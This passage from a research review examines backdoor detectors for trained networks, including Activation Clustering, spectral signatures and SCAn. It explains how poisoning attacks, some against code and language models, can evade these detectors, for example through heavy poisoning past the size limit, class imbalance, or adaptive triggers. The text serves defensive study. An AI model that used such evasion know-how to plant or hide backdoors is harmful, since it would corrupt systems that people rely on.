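In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) ran more demanding tests on two datasets. PneumoniaMNIST has 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten equal classes. Tamang used the standard BadNets attack, drawing a white 3 × 3 pixel square near the bottom right corner of some images and relabelling them all as one target class.

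For each dataset, Tamang poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the examples and trained five networks from different random seeds at each rate, for 40 runs in all. The 0% runs show how the detectors behave when no examples are poisoned.

The version of Activation Clustering in these tests differs slightly from the 2018 version. It uses principal component analysis instead of ICA and takes its vectors from the last of three convolutional blocks. It also relies on the size rule alone, flagging the smaller cluster of a class if that cluster holds at most 35% of the class and otherwise flagging nothing. The results therefore provide little evidence about the retraining rule, which did best in 2018.

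Tamang compared clustering with the spectral signature, which scores an example by how far it lies from its class average along the direction in which the class varies most. A fused score weighted the two methods equally. In the table, backdoor success is the share of test images from outside the target class that the network assigned to the target class when they contained the white square.

| Dataset and poison | Backdoor success | Clustering, true-positive rate | Spectral signature, AUROC | Fused score, AUROC |
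|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 98.9% | 0.996 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 100.0% | 0.995 | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 0.916 | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 0.960 | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 0.000 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, clustering worked about as well as it had in 2018. At 10% poison, it flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each of five runs, with no false alarms. This was true even for a network that had trained so badly that it classified only 46.8% of clean test images correctly.

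On CIFAR-10 at 10% poison, clustering flagged no examples in any of the five networks, even though the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

### When poison fills half the class

The likely cause is the 35% limit. Tamang writes p for the poison's share of the whole dataset (unrelated to the p in the retraining rule) and q for the target class's original share. The attack moves images into the target class, which grows from q to q + p, so poison makes up p/(q + p) of it.

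Each class of CIFAR-10 starts with 5,000 images, so q = 0.10:

- At 1% poison, the attacker adds 500 images to the target class, and 500 of 5,500 is 9%.
- At 5%, the attacker adds 2,500, and 2,500 of 7,500 is 33%.
- At 10%, the attacker adds 5,000, and 5,000 of 10,000 is 50%.

If k-means separates poison from clean images, the poisoned cluster is well under the limit at 1% poison, just under it at 5% and far over it at 10%. At 10%, the program treats the class as clean because its two clusters are about equal in size. The normal X-rays are a larger share of their dataset (q = 0.258), so even at 10% poison, only 28% of the class was poisoned, and the limit did no harm.

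Tamang checked part of this account against the saved output. The target class did contain 10,000 images, half of them poisoned, and the program flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of the five runs. Given how the rule works, the smaller cluster must have held more than 35% of every class, including the target class.

Tamang did not confirm that the two clusters in the target class were the poisoned and clean images. K-means might have split the class another way, such as dogs and cats in one cluster and lorries in the other, and the program would still have reported nothing. A split between poisoned and clean images is plausible, because in the X-ray data the flagged images were almost exactly the poisoned ones. Checking the cluster assignments for CIFAR-10 would show how k-means divided the class.

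The result at 5% was also closer to failure than the true-positive rate of 0.960 suggests. The program ignores any cluster with more than 2,625 of the 7,500 images. K-means had put about 2,400 poisoned images in the flagged cluster, so about 230 more clean images there would have made the program ignore it, and the true-positive rate would have dropped to zero.

A poisoning rate means little unless we also know the class sizes. By the same arithmetic, poison passes the 35% limit at about 5.4% of the data in a dataset with ten equal classes, and at about 0.54% with 100 equal classes. If poison reached 5% in the 100-class dataset, it would make up 83% of the target class. Even if k-means separated the two groups perfectly, the size rule would then flag the clean images and keep the poison.

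Raising the limit would produce more false alarms, and lowering it would miss more poison. On clean CIFAR-10 data, two of the five runs produced false alarms, flagging 1,731 and 1,499 images, while the other three flagged none. Tamang couldn't explain this but suggested that some networks might develop subgroups within a class that have nothing to do with poison. The counts are consistent with that idea, since they equal 34.6% and 30.0% of one class of 5,000, as we would expect if a single clean class had split just unevenly enough to fall under the limit. Two of the clean classes in the 2018 tests also split 30/70.

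The retraining rule doesn't depend on cluster size, so it might have caught the poison at 10%. Tamang didn't try it.

Fusing the two methods did not help in the hardest case. Clustering flagged no examples, so the fused score was the same as the spectral score. The spectral signature's AUROC had also fallen almost to chance, probably because the average of two equal groups lies midway between them, so neither group stands out.

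Elsewhere, the fused score beat the spectral signature alone in every test. Tamang leaves open whether it also beat clustering alone, because clustering gives only a yes or no for each example, and its true-positive rate can't be compared with an AUROC. But a yes-or-no flag also has an AUROC, equal to (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate)/2 if ties count as half. For the X-rays at 10% poison, clustering's AUROC is 0.998 and the fused score's is 0.996, so fusion did not improve on clustering there.

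Tamang also tried flagging an image only if both methods flagged it, with the spectral signature limited to the top 10% of each class. In one run on the X-rays with 5% poison, this cut the share of poisoned images found from 100% to 61.7%, with no false alarms either way. The loss seems to come from the 10% cutoff. The target class had 1,449 images, so the spectral signature could flag only 145 of them, and the combined rule found exactly 145 of the 235 poisoned images.

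### Poison of other kinds

Planting poison lets testers check whether a method finds it. When Activation Clustering finds 471 of 471 poisoned X-rays, we know that the clusters matched a real difference in the data, which no one can confirm for ACE's jerseys. But the testers chose the difference, and they used fixed, conspicuous triggers on examples with false labels. Chen and colleagues used a corner pattern, a sticky note and a signature, and Tamang used a white square. High scores on these triggers don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who chose something else, and still less whether the clusters in a clean class mean anything.

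In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with Activation Clustering as one of 12 existing defences for comparison. They made sure that each backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. They also made the classes unequal in size, as they often are in practice, and had the attacker move images from the small classes into the largest one.

The table shows how Activation Clustering did against five of the attacks when one class was 2 or 100 times as large as each of the other nine. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images the method flagged, then the share of clean images it flagged.

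| Attack | Trigger | Largest class 2 times as large | Largest class 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small visible patch | 56.1% / 16.1% | 39.2% / 0.4% |
| Blend | Faint pattern over the image | 42.7% / 13.5% | 21.2% / 2.9% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 58.3% / 6.7% | 32.5% / 6.8% |
| Adaptive-Blend | Faint pattern, designed to blend in among the activations too | 21.3% / 12.6% | 10.5% / 4.6% |
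| Narcissus | Subtle changes, labels left correct | 3.6% / 21.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

These figures are far below those of 2018. Against Narcissus at the milder imbalance, the method flagged clean images six times as often as poisoned ones, so flagging images at random would have worked better. Adaptive-Blend largely evades the defence by attacking latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples of one label form separate groups in activation space. In 2018, Chen and colleagues had written that they saw no obvious way for an attacker to get round their defence.

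Even BadNets became harder to detect as the classes grew more unequal. On MNIST, Activation Clustering found 61.8% of the BadNets poison when the largest class was twice the size of the others, 31.5% when it was 100 times the size, and 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. Lin and colleagues attribute this to judging examples by the statistics of their class, because a very large class dominates those statistics and small classes supply too little data.

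Tamang's formula suggests another reason. If one class is 100 times as large as each of nine others, it holds about 92% of the data, so poison that makes up 1% of the dataset makes up only about 1% of that class, compared with 9% when ten classes are equal. K-means can usually reduce squared distances more by splitting a large clean group in half than by separating a tiny poisoned one.

The comparison warrants some caution. Lin and colleagues were presenting their own detector, which adds random noise to an image and checks how much the network's answer changes. They ran the older methods with recommended settings and didn't adjust them for unequal classes. They also reported averages over several runs without the spread, so an average of 56.1% could mean that the method found about half of the poison each time, or nearly all of it in some runs and nearly none in others. The second is quite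 possible, since clustering found either over 90% of the poison or none of it in Tamang's results.

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, list Activation Clustering among the methods for cleaning training data. They consider these methods effective against many attacks that combine false labels with a visible patch, but much weaker when every poisoned image has a different trigger. NIST also lists Activation Clustering, and adds that data cleaning works better when poison is a relatively large share of the training data and worse against stealthy attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, the method found 96% of the poison at a poisoning rate of 5% and none at 10%. With a size limit, it can fail when there is too much poison as well as when there is too little.

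### How researchers evaluate defences now

Like Activation Clustering, many other backdoor defences have been tested on easy cases. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to evade it. Only nine papers measured how stealthy the attacks were.

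Abad and colleagues then tested 15 defences at their default settings in more than 3,000 experiments. Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on harder datasets. Some left the backdoor in place, while others removed it but ruined the network's accuracy on clean inputs.

Activation Clustering wasn't among the 15, but the spectral signature was. After the spectral defence was applied on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the backdoor still worked 41% of the time when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and 95% of the time when 20% was. These figures are averages over several attacks and networks. They show how badly a defence that looks for unusual activations can do when the dataset has many classes and the attacker poisons a lot of the data, though they don't measure Activation Clustering itself.

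Their recommendations include using varied datasets, networks and attacks, testing against adaptive attackers, repeating runs and giving a measure of spread, and reporting what the defence does when there is no attack. The 2018 tests meet some of these standards, since they include both images and text and examine clean classes, but they had no adaptive attacker. Tamang's study repeats every run five times and includes clean controls. Its two most informative findings, the absence of alarms at 10% and the false alarms that appeared with only some random seeds, depend on this. But it uses only one attack and two sets of small images. Lin and colleagues cover many more attacks but report no spread for the older methods.

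Activation Clustering is still used in larger systems. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to federated learning, where many participants train a shared network without showing one another their data. Each participant uses clustering and spectral signatures to pick out suspicious examples, then trains a small generator to imitate them. A central server combines the generators, produces artificial examples that resemble the trigger, and trains the shared network to stop linking them to the target class.

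This reduced the backdoor's success rate to as little as 3.88% on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, with up to 40% of the participants malicious, while ordinary accuracy stayed above 91%. The clustering may not need to be very accurate, because the generator only has to learn roughly what the trigger looks like. However, the system relies on malicious participants to follow the rest of the procedure honestly, including the search for their own poison.

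## When theory says poisoned examples can be found

A theorem can cover every case that meets its conditions, whereas an experiment with planted poison shows only how a detector did on one dataset with one trigger. The 2018 paper on Activation Clustering has no theorem, but *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proves one for the spectral signature. The arithmetic in that theorem explains some of the failures in later tests.

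### Scoring examples along one direction

Like Activation Clustering, the spectral signature needs a network trained on the suspect data, and it treats each class separately. The procedure is:

1. Average the class's activation vectors and subtract the average from each one.
2. Find the direction v in which the centred vectors vary most.
3. Score each example by ((a − m) · v)², where a is its activation vector and m is the class average.
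4. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest amount of poison the defender thinks possible.
5. After doing this for every class, train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Tran and colleagues expected training to amplify the trigger's signal, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label. When they applied the same scoring to raw pixels, it did not separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

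They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using a single coloured pixel or a small shape as the trigger. Nine of the 16 runs in their main results removed every poisoned image, and the worst left 57 out of 250. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. They also merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets", to see whether more natural variation would hide the poisoned images, and the method still removed all of them from that class.

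These tests gave the defender a large advantage, because the experimenters knew how much poison they had added. The procedure is also wasteful, because to catch 500 poisoned images it discards 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total.

### How far apart the groups must be

Let ε be the poison's share of a class, with ε below one half. Tran and colleagues call the clean and poisoned groups ε-spectrally separable if some cutoff t satisfies both of these conditions:

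- Pr(|(a − m) · v| > t) < ε for clean examples
- Pr(|(a − m) · v| < t) < ε for poisoned examples

In other words, few clean examples lie beyond the cutoff and few poisoned ones lie within it. Suppose a class has 950 clean and 50 poisoned examples, so ε = 0.05. A suitable cutoff would miss at most 2 poisoned examples but could flag up to 47 clean ones.

By the lemma, the groups are separable if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. For ε = 0.05, the threshold is 6σ²/0.05 = 120σ², so the condition holds when the means are at least about 11σ apart.

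The first part of the argument is that v points roughly from one mean to the other. A gap of length D between the means adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line joining them, which here is 0.0475 × 120σ² = 5.7σ². The spread within the groups contributes at most σ² in any direction, so v, the direction of greatest variation, must lie close to that line. The gap measured along v is still at least 9.9σ.

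The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality. For data of any shape, at most 1/k² of the points lie k or more standard deviations from their mean, which is 5% when k = 4.47. The class average lies about 0.5σ from the clean mean and 9.45σ from the poisoned mean. At least 95% of the clean examples are therefore within 0.5σ + 4.47σ = 4.97σ of the class average. At least 95% of the poisoned examples are more than 9.45σ − 4.47σ = 4.98σ from it, which leaves just enough room for a cutoff between the two distances.

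Two groups with a gap of 11σ along the right direction can still look thoroughly mixed by overall distance. If a layer has 128 units and a group spreads equally in all directions, a typical member lies √128σ, or about 11σ, from its own group's mean. This is consistent with Tran and colleagues' finding that the lengths of the activation vectors overlapped substantially between clean and poisoned images.

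The lemma gives a sufficient condition, and real data can separate without meeting it. In one experiment, adding poisoned aeroplanes to the bird class moved the class average by 6.2 units. If there were 500 poisoned images, this shift was one eleventh of the gap between the clean and poisoned averages, so the gap was about 68 units. That is about 4σ, based on the paper's figures for the spread of the clean birds, while the lemma requires 8σ. The method still removed nearly all the poison in runs of this kind. Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and real activations are probably easier to separate than that.

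### When poison fills half the class

Suppose 19 clean examples have the value 0 and one poisoned example has the value 20. Their average is 1, so each clean example scores 1² = 1 and the poisoned one scores 19² = 361. With ten clean and ten poisoned examples, the average is 10 and every example scores 10² = 100.

In general, if the clean and poisoned means are a distance D apart, the class average lies between them, εD from the clean mean and (1 − ε)D from the poisoned mean. The poisoned offset is therefore (1 − ε)/ε times the clean offset, and the poisoned score is ((1 − ε)/ε)² times the clean score. The table ignores the spread within each group.

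| Poison's share of the class | Poisoned offset ÷ clean offset | Poisoned score ÷ clean score | Variance added by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,801 | 0.01D² |
| 5% | 19 | 361 | 0.05D² |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 0.09D² |
| One third | 2 | 4 | 0.22D² |
| One half | 1 | 1 | 0.25D² |

At one half, the scores are equal and the lemma no longer applies. This helps to explain why the spectral signature fell almost to chance in Tamang's CIFAR-10 runs at 10% poison. Beyond one half, clean examples score higher, so the defender would mostly remove clean data.

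The last column shows that the right direction is easiest to find when the poison makes up half the class. The two groups then lie at −D/2 and D/2 along v, so a method that looked for two groups in that direction could still separate them. Only squaring the projections removes the difference, because it gives both groups the same value.

Trouble can start well before one half. Suppose the clean examples are split evenly between the values −1 and 1, the poisoned ones are split evenly between 3 and 5, and 40% of the class is poison. Then σ = 1, and the squared gap of 16 exceeds 6/0.4 = 15, so the lemma as printed promises separability. But the class average is 1.6, and the scores are:

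| Value | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Clean | 6.76 |
| 1 | Clean | 0.36 |
| 3 | Poisoned | 1.96 |
| 5 | Poisoned | 11.56 |

Half of the clean examples outscore half of the poisoned ones, so no cutoff separates the two groups. The published proof omits a factor of 1 − 2ε. The omission makes little difference when ε is small, but the factor falls to zero at ε = 1/2. The calculation for 5% above accounts for this factor, so the bound holds in that case. K-means with k = 2 would separate these four values perfectly.

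### Testing one group against two

Even when the scores separate poisoned examples from clean ones well, the defender has to choose how many examples to remove. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) criticizes the spectral signature method for assuming that defenders know an upper limit on the amount of poisoned data, which they seldom do.

The number of directions matters too. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the method on language models that summarise code. In six of nine attack scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones, which combine ten directions. In one scenario, the backdoor still worked every time under the usual settings but only 4% of the time under the best ones. With 1% of examples poisoned, using ten or more directions cut the backdoor's average success rate to 11%, compared with 98% for three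 or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better.

The table above suggests why. A small amount of poison adds so little variance that its direction may rank well below several natural ones. But a defender can't copy the best settings, because Le and colleagues found them by retraining the model under each setting and testing it with the trigger.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the fixed cutoff with SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), a statistical test of whether a class looks like one group or two. SCAn treats each activation vector as the sum of an identity, which is the same for every member of a class, and a variation. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation includes pose and expression. SCAn assumes that variation follows the same distribution in every class. A poisoned class has two identities instead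 of one, because the poisoned examples have a different identity from the real members.

SCAn uses clean data to estimate how activations normally vary. For each class, it then fits a single normal distribution and a mixture of two, using this estimate as the spread of every distribution. It finds the two groups much as k-means does, by alternating between assigning examples and recalculating the centres, but gives less weight to differences in directions where activations normally vary a lot.

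The test statistic measures how much closer the examples are to the nearest of two centres than to a single centre. For the list 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11, the sum of squared distances falls from 100 with one centre to 4 with two, a reduction of 96. For 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, it falls from 17.5 to 4, a reduction of 13.5. K-means with two centres gives the same sum for both lists, but the comparison with one centre shows that the first list is much more clearly split into two groups.

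Two centres always fit at least as well as one, so SCAn compares the improvement across classes. It takes the distance of each class's adjusted statistic from the median and divides it by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. If the result is above e² (about 7.4), SCAn marks the class as poisoned. For example, if five classes have adjusted statistics of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, the median is 3 and the median distance is 1. The last class gets 47/1.4826 = 31.7, and the others all get less than 1.4.

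This rule works only when there are several classes and most of them are clean. With two classes, both are equally far from the median and always score 0.67, so SCAn could never flag either class in a dataset such as Tamang's chest X-rays.

SCAn also needs some data that the defender trusts. Tang and colleagues used 10% of each dataset in their main tests, though 0.3% was enough in one experiment. The method still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were contaminated. It needed more clean data when the attacker targeted many classes. With 21 of 43 kinds of road sign targeted, it needed 18% of the dataset.

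SCAn identified at least 99.5% of the poisoned classes in tests with ordinary backdoors in road signs and CIFAR-10, without flagging any clean ones, but so did Activation Clustering. SCAn did much worse in a later comparison in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which introduces a competing detector. On CIFAR-10 at 1% poison, SCAn identified the right target class less than 20% of the time. At 0.5%, both SCAn and Activation Clustering found almost no poison. One possible reason is that the assumption of shared variation suits faces and road signs better than CIFAR-10, where frogs and lorries vary in different ways.

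### When a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that every detector has to make some assumption of this kind. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Methods that remove outliers have guarantees only if we know something about the distribution of the clean data.
2. For photographs, we have almost no formal description of that distribution.
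3. A trigger is a pattern that appears in some training examples and helps to predict their label. Ordinary features of the data also fit this description.
4. A trigger can look natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cats and left the labels correct. The trained network then leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.
5. A natural feature can act as a trigger without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball".
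6. Therefore, without further assumptions, nothing in the data distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature.

If two datasets are identical, but an attacker added the hats in one and cat owners did in the other, any detector that sees only the data must give the same answer for both. It seems to follow that the data alone can't show whether a dataset contains a backdoor, if "backdoor" means something an attacker planted. The hat experiment is weaker support for this, because a detector might detect that the hats were pasted in. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that more careful editing could make the images look more natural.

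The argument implies that successful detection depends on an assumption that might be false, but not that detection fails in practice. Activation Clustering and the spectral signature method assume latent separability, which can fail against an attacker who anticipates it.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a related result about detecting whether a training set contains a backdoor. If there are infinitely many possible examples, and clean and backdoored examples can overlap to some degree, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing, even when it is given an exact description of the clean distribution.

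If the number of possible examples is finite, detection is possible in principle, but the training set must grow roughly with the square root of that number. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST-sized greyscale images, so a universal detector would need more than 10⁹⁰⁰ training images. This is a worst-case result that includes clean distributions that look nothing like real photographs. Pichler and colleagues say that detectors can still work in specific scenarios.

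Natural backdoors like the tennis ball are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 natural backdoors in 56 ordinary models from the internet. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture changed the answer to a single class for 94% of the validation images. In a model that classified film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the result for 90% of the test reviews.

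Tao and colleagues then tried Activation Clustering on natural backdoors in ImageNet models. For each label, they calculated the silhouette score of a set of clean images and of a set that also contained images with the trigger. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers. Tao and colleagues attribute this to natural backdoors using features the network has learned for its normal task. If so, there is no reason to expect the network to represent the triggered images separately.

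The silhouette score may be partly responsible, since in the 2018 tests it failed to detect poison that k-means had separated almost perfectly. Overlapping scores therefore don't prove that the clusters mixed clean and triggered images.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Some assumption is unavoidable, and Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They chose this assumption because they could tie it to the attack's success. They define a feature as any function that outputs 1 if an input has some property and 0 if it doesn't. A feature's support is the set of training examples that have the property.

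To measure strength, they train many networks on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average output for examples with the feature when exactly k other such examples were in the training subset. In their experiments, the output is the margin by which the network favours the example's label. The feature's strength at k is:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more picture of a rare dog breed might help the network a lot with other pictures of that breed, while one more picture with grass in it would change little.

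The formal assumption is that, at a chosen point such as k = p/2, the trigger is stronger by some margin than every other feature that also has p supporting examples. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by noting that a successful backdoor has a low g(0) and a high g(p), so g must rise steeply somewhere in between.

That justification can fail if the steep rise doesn't happen at the chosen point, or if some natural feature rises even more steeply. The first problem appeared in one of the eight CIFAR-10 settings. When the networks were trained on random halves of a dataset with 5% poison, they had already learned the trigger so well that more poisoned examples made no difference, and the measured strength was about zero. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. In the other seven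 settings, the AUROC was at least 0.97 without this change.

Their detector looks for groups of training examples that strongly reinforce one another's labels and removes the examples that appear most often in these groups. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy on images with the trigger for four of the eight settings. In the last two of these, the poisoned images kept their correct labels.

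| Setting | No defence | Activation Clustering | Spectral signature | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% poison | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% poison | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% poison | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% poison | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

The strongest-feature method restored accuracy to between 83% and 85% in all eight settings. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an existing defence, did slightly better in six and worse in two. It doesn't use activations either. It assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones.

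The new method takes a lot of computation, since Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each setting. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method will flag the examples with that feature instead. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because such a feature would make a more effective backdoor. But the defender could delete genuine photographs that the network needs.

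## People and language models judging the clusters

Researchers have no list of a network's concepts to check the clusters against, so they ask people, and increasingly language models, whether the members of a cluster belong together.

### Odd ones out and one-word names

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's clusters with two questionnaires, each answered by 30 people. In the first, every question showed six images, five of which shared a concept, and participants had to find the one that didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's clusters and 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants chose the right image 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled concepts. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

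Both scores are too close to the maximum to rank the two sources. The test does show that the images ACE displays for a concept look alike to people.

The second questionnaire also had 15 questions that counted toward the results. Each showed four segments from one ACE concept beside four random segments from photographs of the same class, and participants chose the more meaningful set. They picked the ACE concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

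In one question, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Answers like these differ mostly in how much of the picture the word covers, so 56% probably understates how much people agreed. However, participants also saw the whole photographs that the segments came from, which would have helped them name unclear segments.

Random segments are also a weak baseline. Four patches of blue sky would look more meaningful together than a patch of sky, a wheel, a tree and a piece of road, even if the network did not use the sky at all.

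### What the choice of examples does to the scores

The score of 99% applies only to the centres of the clusters, because participants saw only segments from ACE's trimmed clusters. For example, if the 40 segments that ACE keeps all show wheels but only half of the other 250 do, an odd-one-out question built from the trimmed cluster would always have five wheels and an intruder. Five segments drawn at random from the whole cluster, where 57% show wheels, would all show wheels only about 6% of the time.

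*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measured how much this kind of selection matters for the features of sparse autoencoders, which are the directions an autoencoder has learned. Each question had four short texts in which a feature was active and one in which it wasn't. Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's texts into ten bands by how strongly the feature responded, and took all four active texts from the same band.

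Paulo and Belrose answered the questions themselves for 56 features. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest bands, so showing only the strongest examples would have made the features look more coherent than they were. Guessing would give 20%. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%.

They also gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B a harder version in which all five texts activated the same feature, but four were among its strongest examples and one was among its weakest. The model picked out the weak example 51% of the time. If the strongest examples were typical of the rest, it should have done no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

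ACE scored lower when the alternatives were more alike. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) showed 58 people images with one concept highlighted and asked them to match it to one of five concepts from the same class. Participants matched ACE's concepts correctly 58% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and found only about half of them recognisable. These results are in line with the 45% to 79% that Zhang and colleagues measured for clustering.

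The likely reason for this drop is that concepts from one class resemble one another. Someone who can easily tell an ocean surface from a wheel may confuse a calm ocean with a shiny one. Selection can't explain the drop, because Elisha and colleagues also showed each concept through its ten most typical examples.

Elisha and colleagues compared ACE with their own method, ConEx, which scored 72% for matching and 70% for recognisability. ConEx uses a language model to propose verbal descriptions, such as "yellow beak", and then searches the images for them. Its concepts have names from the start, so we should expect people to recognise them more easily. The study covered only five classes.

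### Guessing a model's verdict from a word cloud

A more demanding test is whether a cluster helps people predict what the model will do. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, tried this with film reviews. They compared hierarchical clustering with their own method, CLVQ-VAE, which assigns each word's activation vector to one of a fixed number of learned vectors. Training adjusts these vectors so that a second network can use them to rebuild the activations of a later layer.

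They chose 19 sentences, roughly half of which the model had misclassified. For each sentence, they found the word that contributed most to the model's prediction, looked up the group containing its activation vector, and drew a word cloud of the group's members. Fourteen annotators, who saw only the word clouds, guessed whether the model had classified each sentence as positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

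| | Clustering | CLVQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.59 | 0.864 |
| Average confidence | 5.98 | 8.44 |
| Guesses that matched the model | 54% | 78% |

Fleiss' kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. With two possible answers, a kappa of 0.59 means that two annotators gave the same answer at least 79% of the time. The annotators largely agreed on what the clustering word clouds meant, but that meaning barely helped them guess the model's verdict. Their guesses matched it only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

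One possible explanation is that the clusters reflected the sentence's true sentiment rather than the model's prediction. Since the model misclassified about half of the sentences, word clouds that conveyed the true sentiment perfectly would match its predictions only about half the time. The published averages can't confirm this, but separate scores for correct and incorrect predictions could.

All 14 annotators judged the same small sample of 19 sentences, so 78% against 54% is roughly 15 sentences against 10. Another 19 sentences could give a different result. Garg and colleagues cite the high kappa as evidence that the sample was large enough, but kappa measures how much the annotators agree about these sentences.

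Four language models also served as judges, on more datasets and models. Each judge was given a sentence, the model's prediction and the contents of each concept, and rated from 1 to 3 how well the concept would support that prediction. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89 and clustering 1.68, both below the "fair" rating of 2. The judges' rankings of the methods agreed strongly for toxic comments (0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1) but weakly for news articles (0.23). These ratings measure whether a concept is a plausible reason for the prediction. A judge given the prediction "sports" will rate a cluster of team names highly whether or not the model relied on it.

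### Labels written by language models

Language models can also write the labels. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) used k-means to sort the activations of models trained on program code into 350 clusters per layer. Computer science students and the language model GPT-4o labelled the same 500 clusters. When GPT-4o was given a carefully written prompt, a single expert judged 95.8% of its labels to be acceptable and 83.2% of its descriptions of the code's function to be better than the students'.

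In a second study, three researchers looked at code snippets that a model had sorted by programming language. They first saw the piece of code that had most influenced the model's answer. By itself, it explained the answer in only 24.3% of cases, because a symbol such as "<" can mean "less than" in many languages but can also be part of the opening tag of a PHP program. The researchers then saw its cluster, whose other members can show which meaning applies. The cluster helped in 48.6% of cases.

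The three agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.525 for the second question. They also read a language model's explanation of the cluster, so some of the benefit may come from that text. Even with the explanation, the clusters didn't help with about half of the predictions, although nearly all the labels in the first study were acceptable.

An acceptable label may still fit only a cluster's most typical members. A stricter check tests whether someone can use the label to place new examples. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes such a check for 64 clusters of texts. A language model wrote a title, a description and membership rules for each cluster, based on the texts nearest the centroid and some texts from neighbouring clusters. The judge then read new texts and chose one of the 64 descriptions for each. It chose correctly 56% of the time, compared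 with the 1.6% expected from guessing.

Another automated test starts from a named concept and looks for a matching cluster. Rumbelow (2026) did this with 500 concepts in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* and got an average AUROC of 0.937. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which clusters activations with HDBSCAN, treats its machine-written labels as hypotheses for people to inspect and does not use them to score the clustering. This is sensible because a fluent label can make a mixed cluster sound coherent.

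Some language models seem able to stand in for people on odd-one-out questions. Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between their own scores for the 56 features and those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, though Claude tended to give lower scores. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B picked the odd one out only 27% of the time, close to guessing.

### Splitting Qwen's activations into 2,048 clusters

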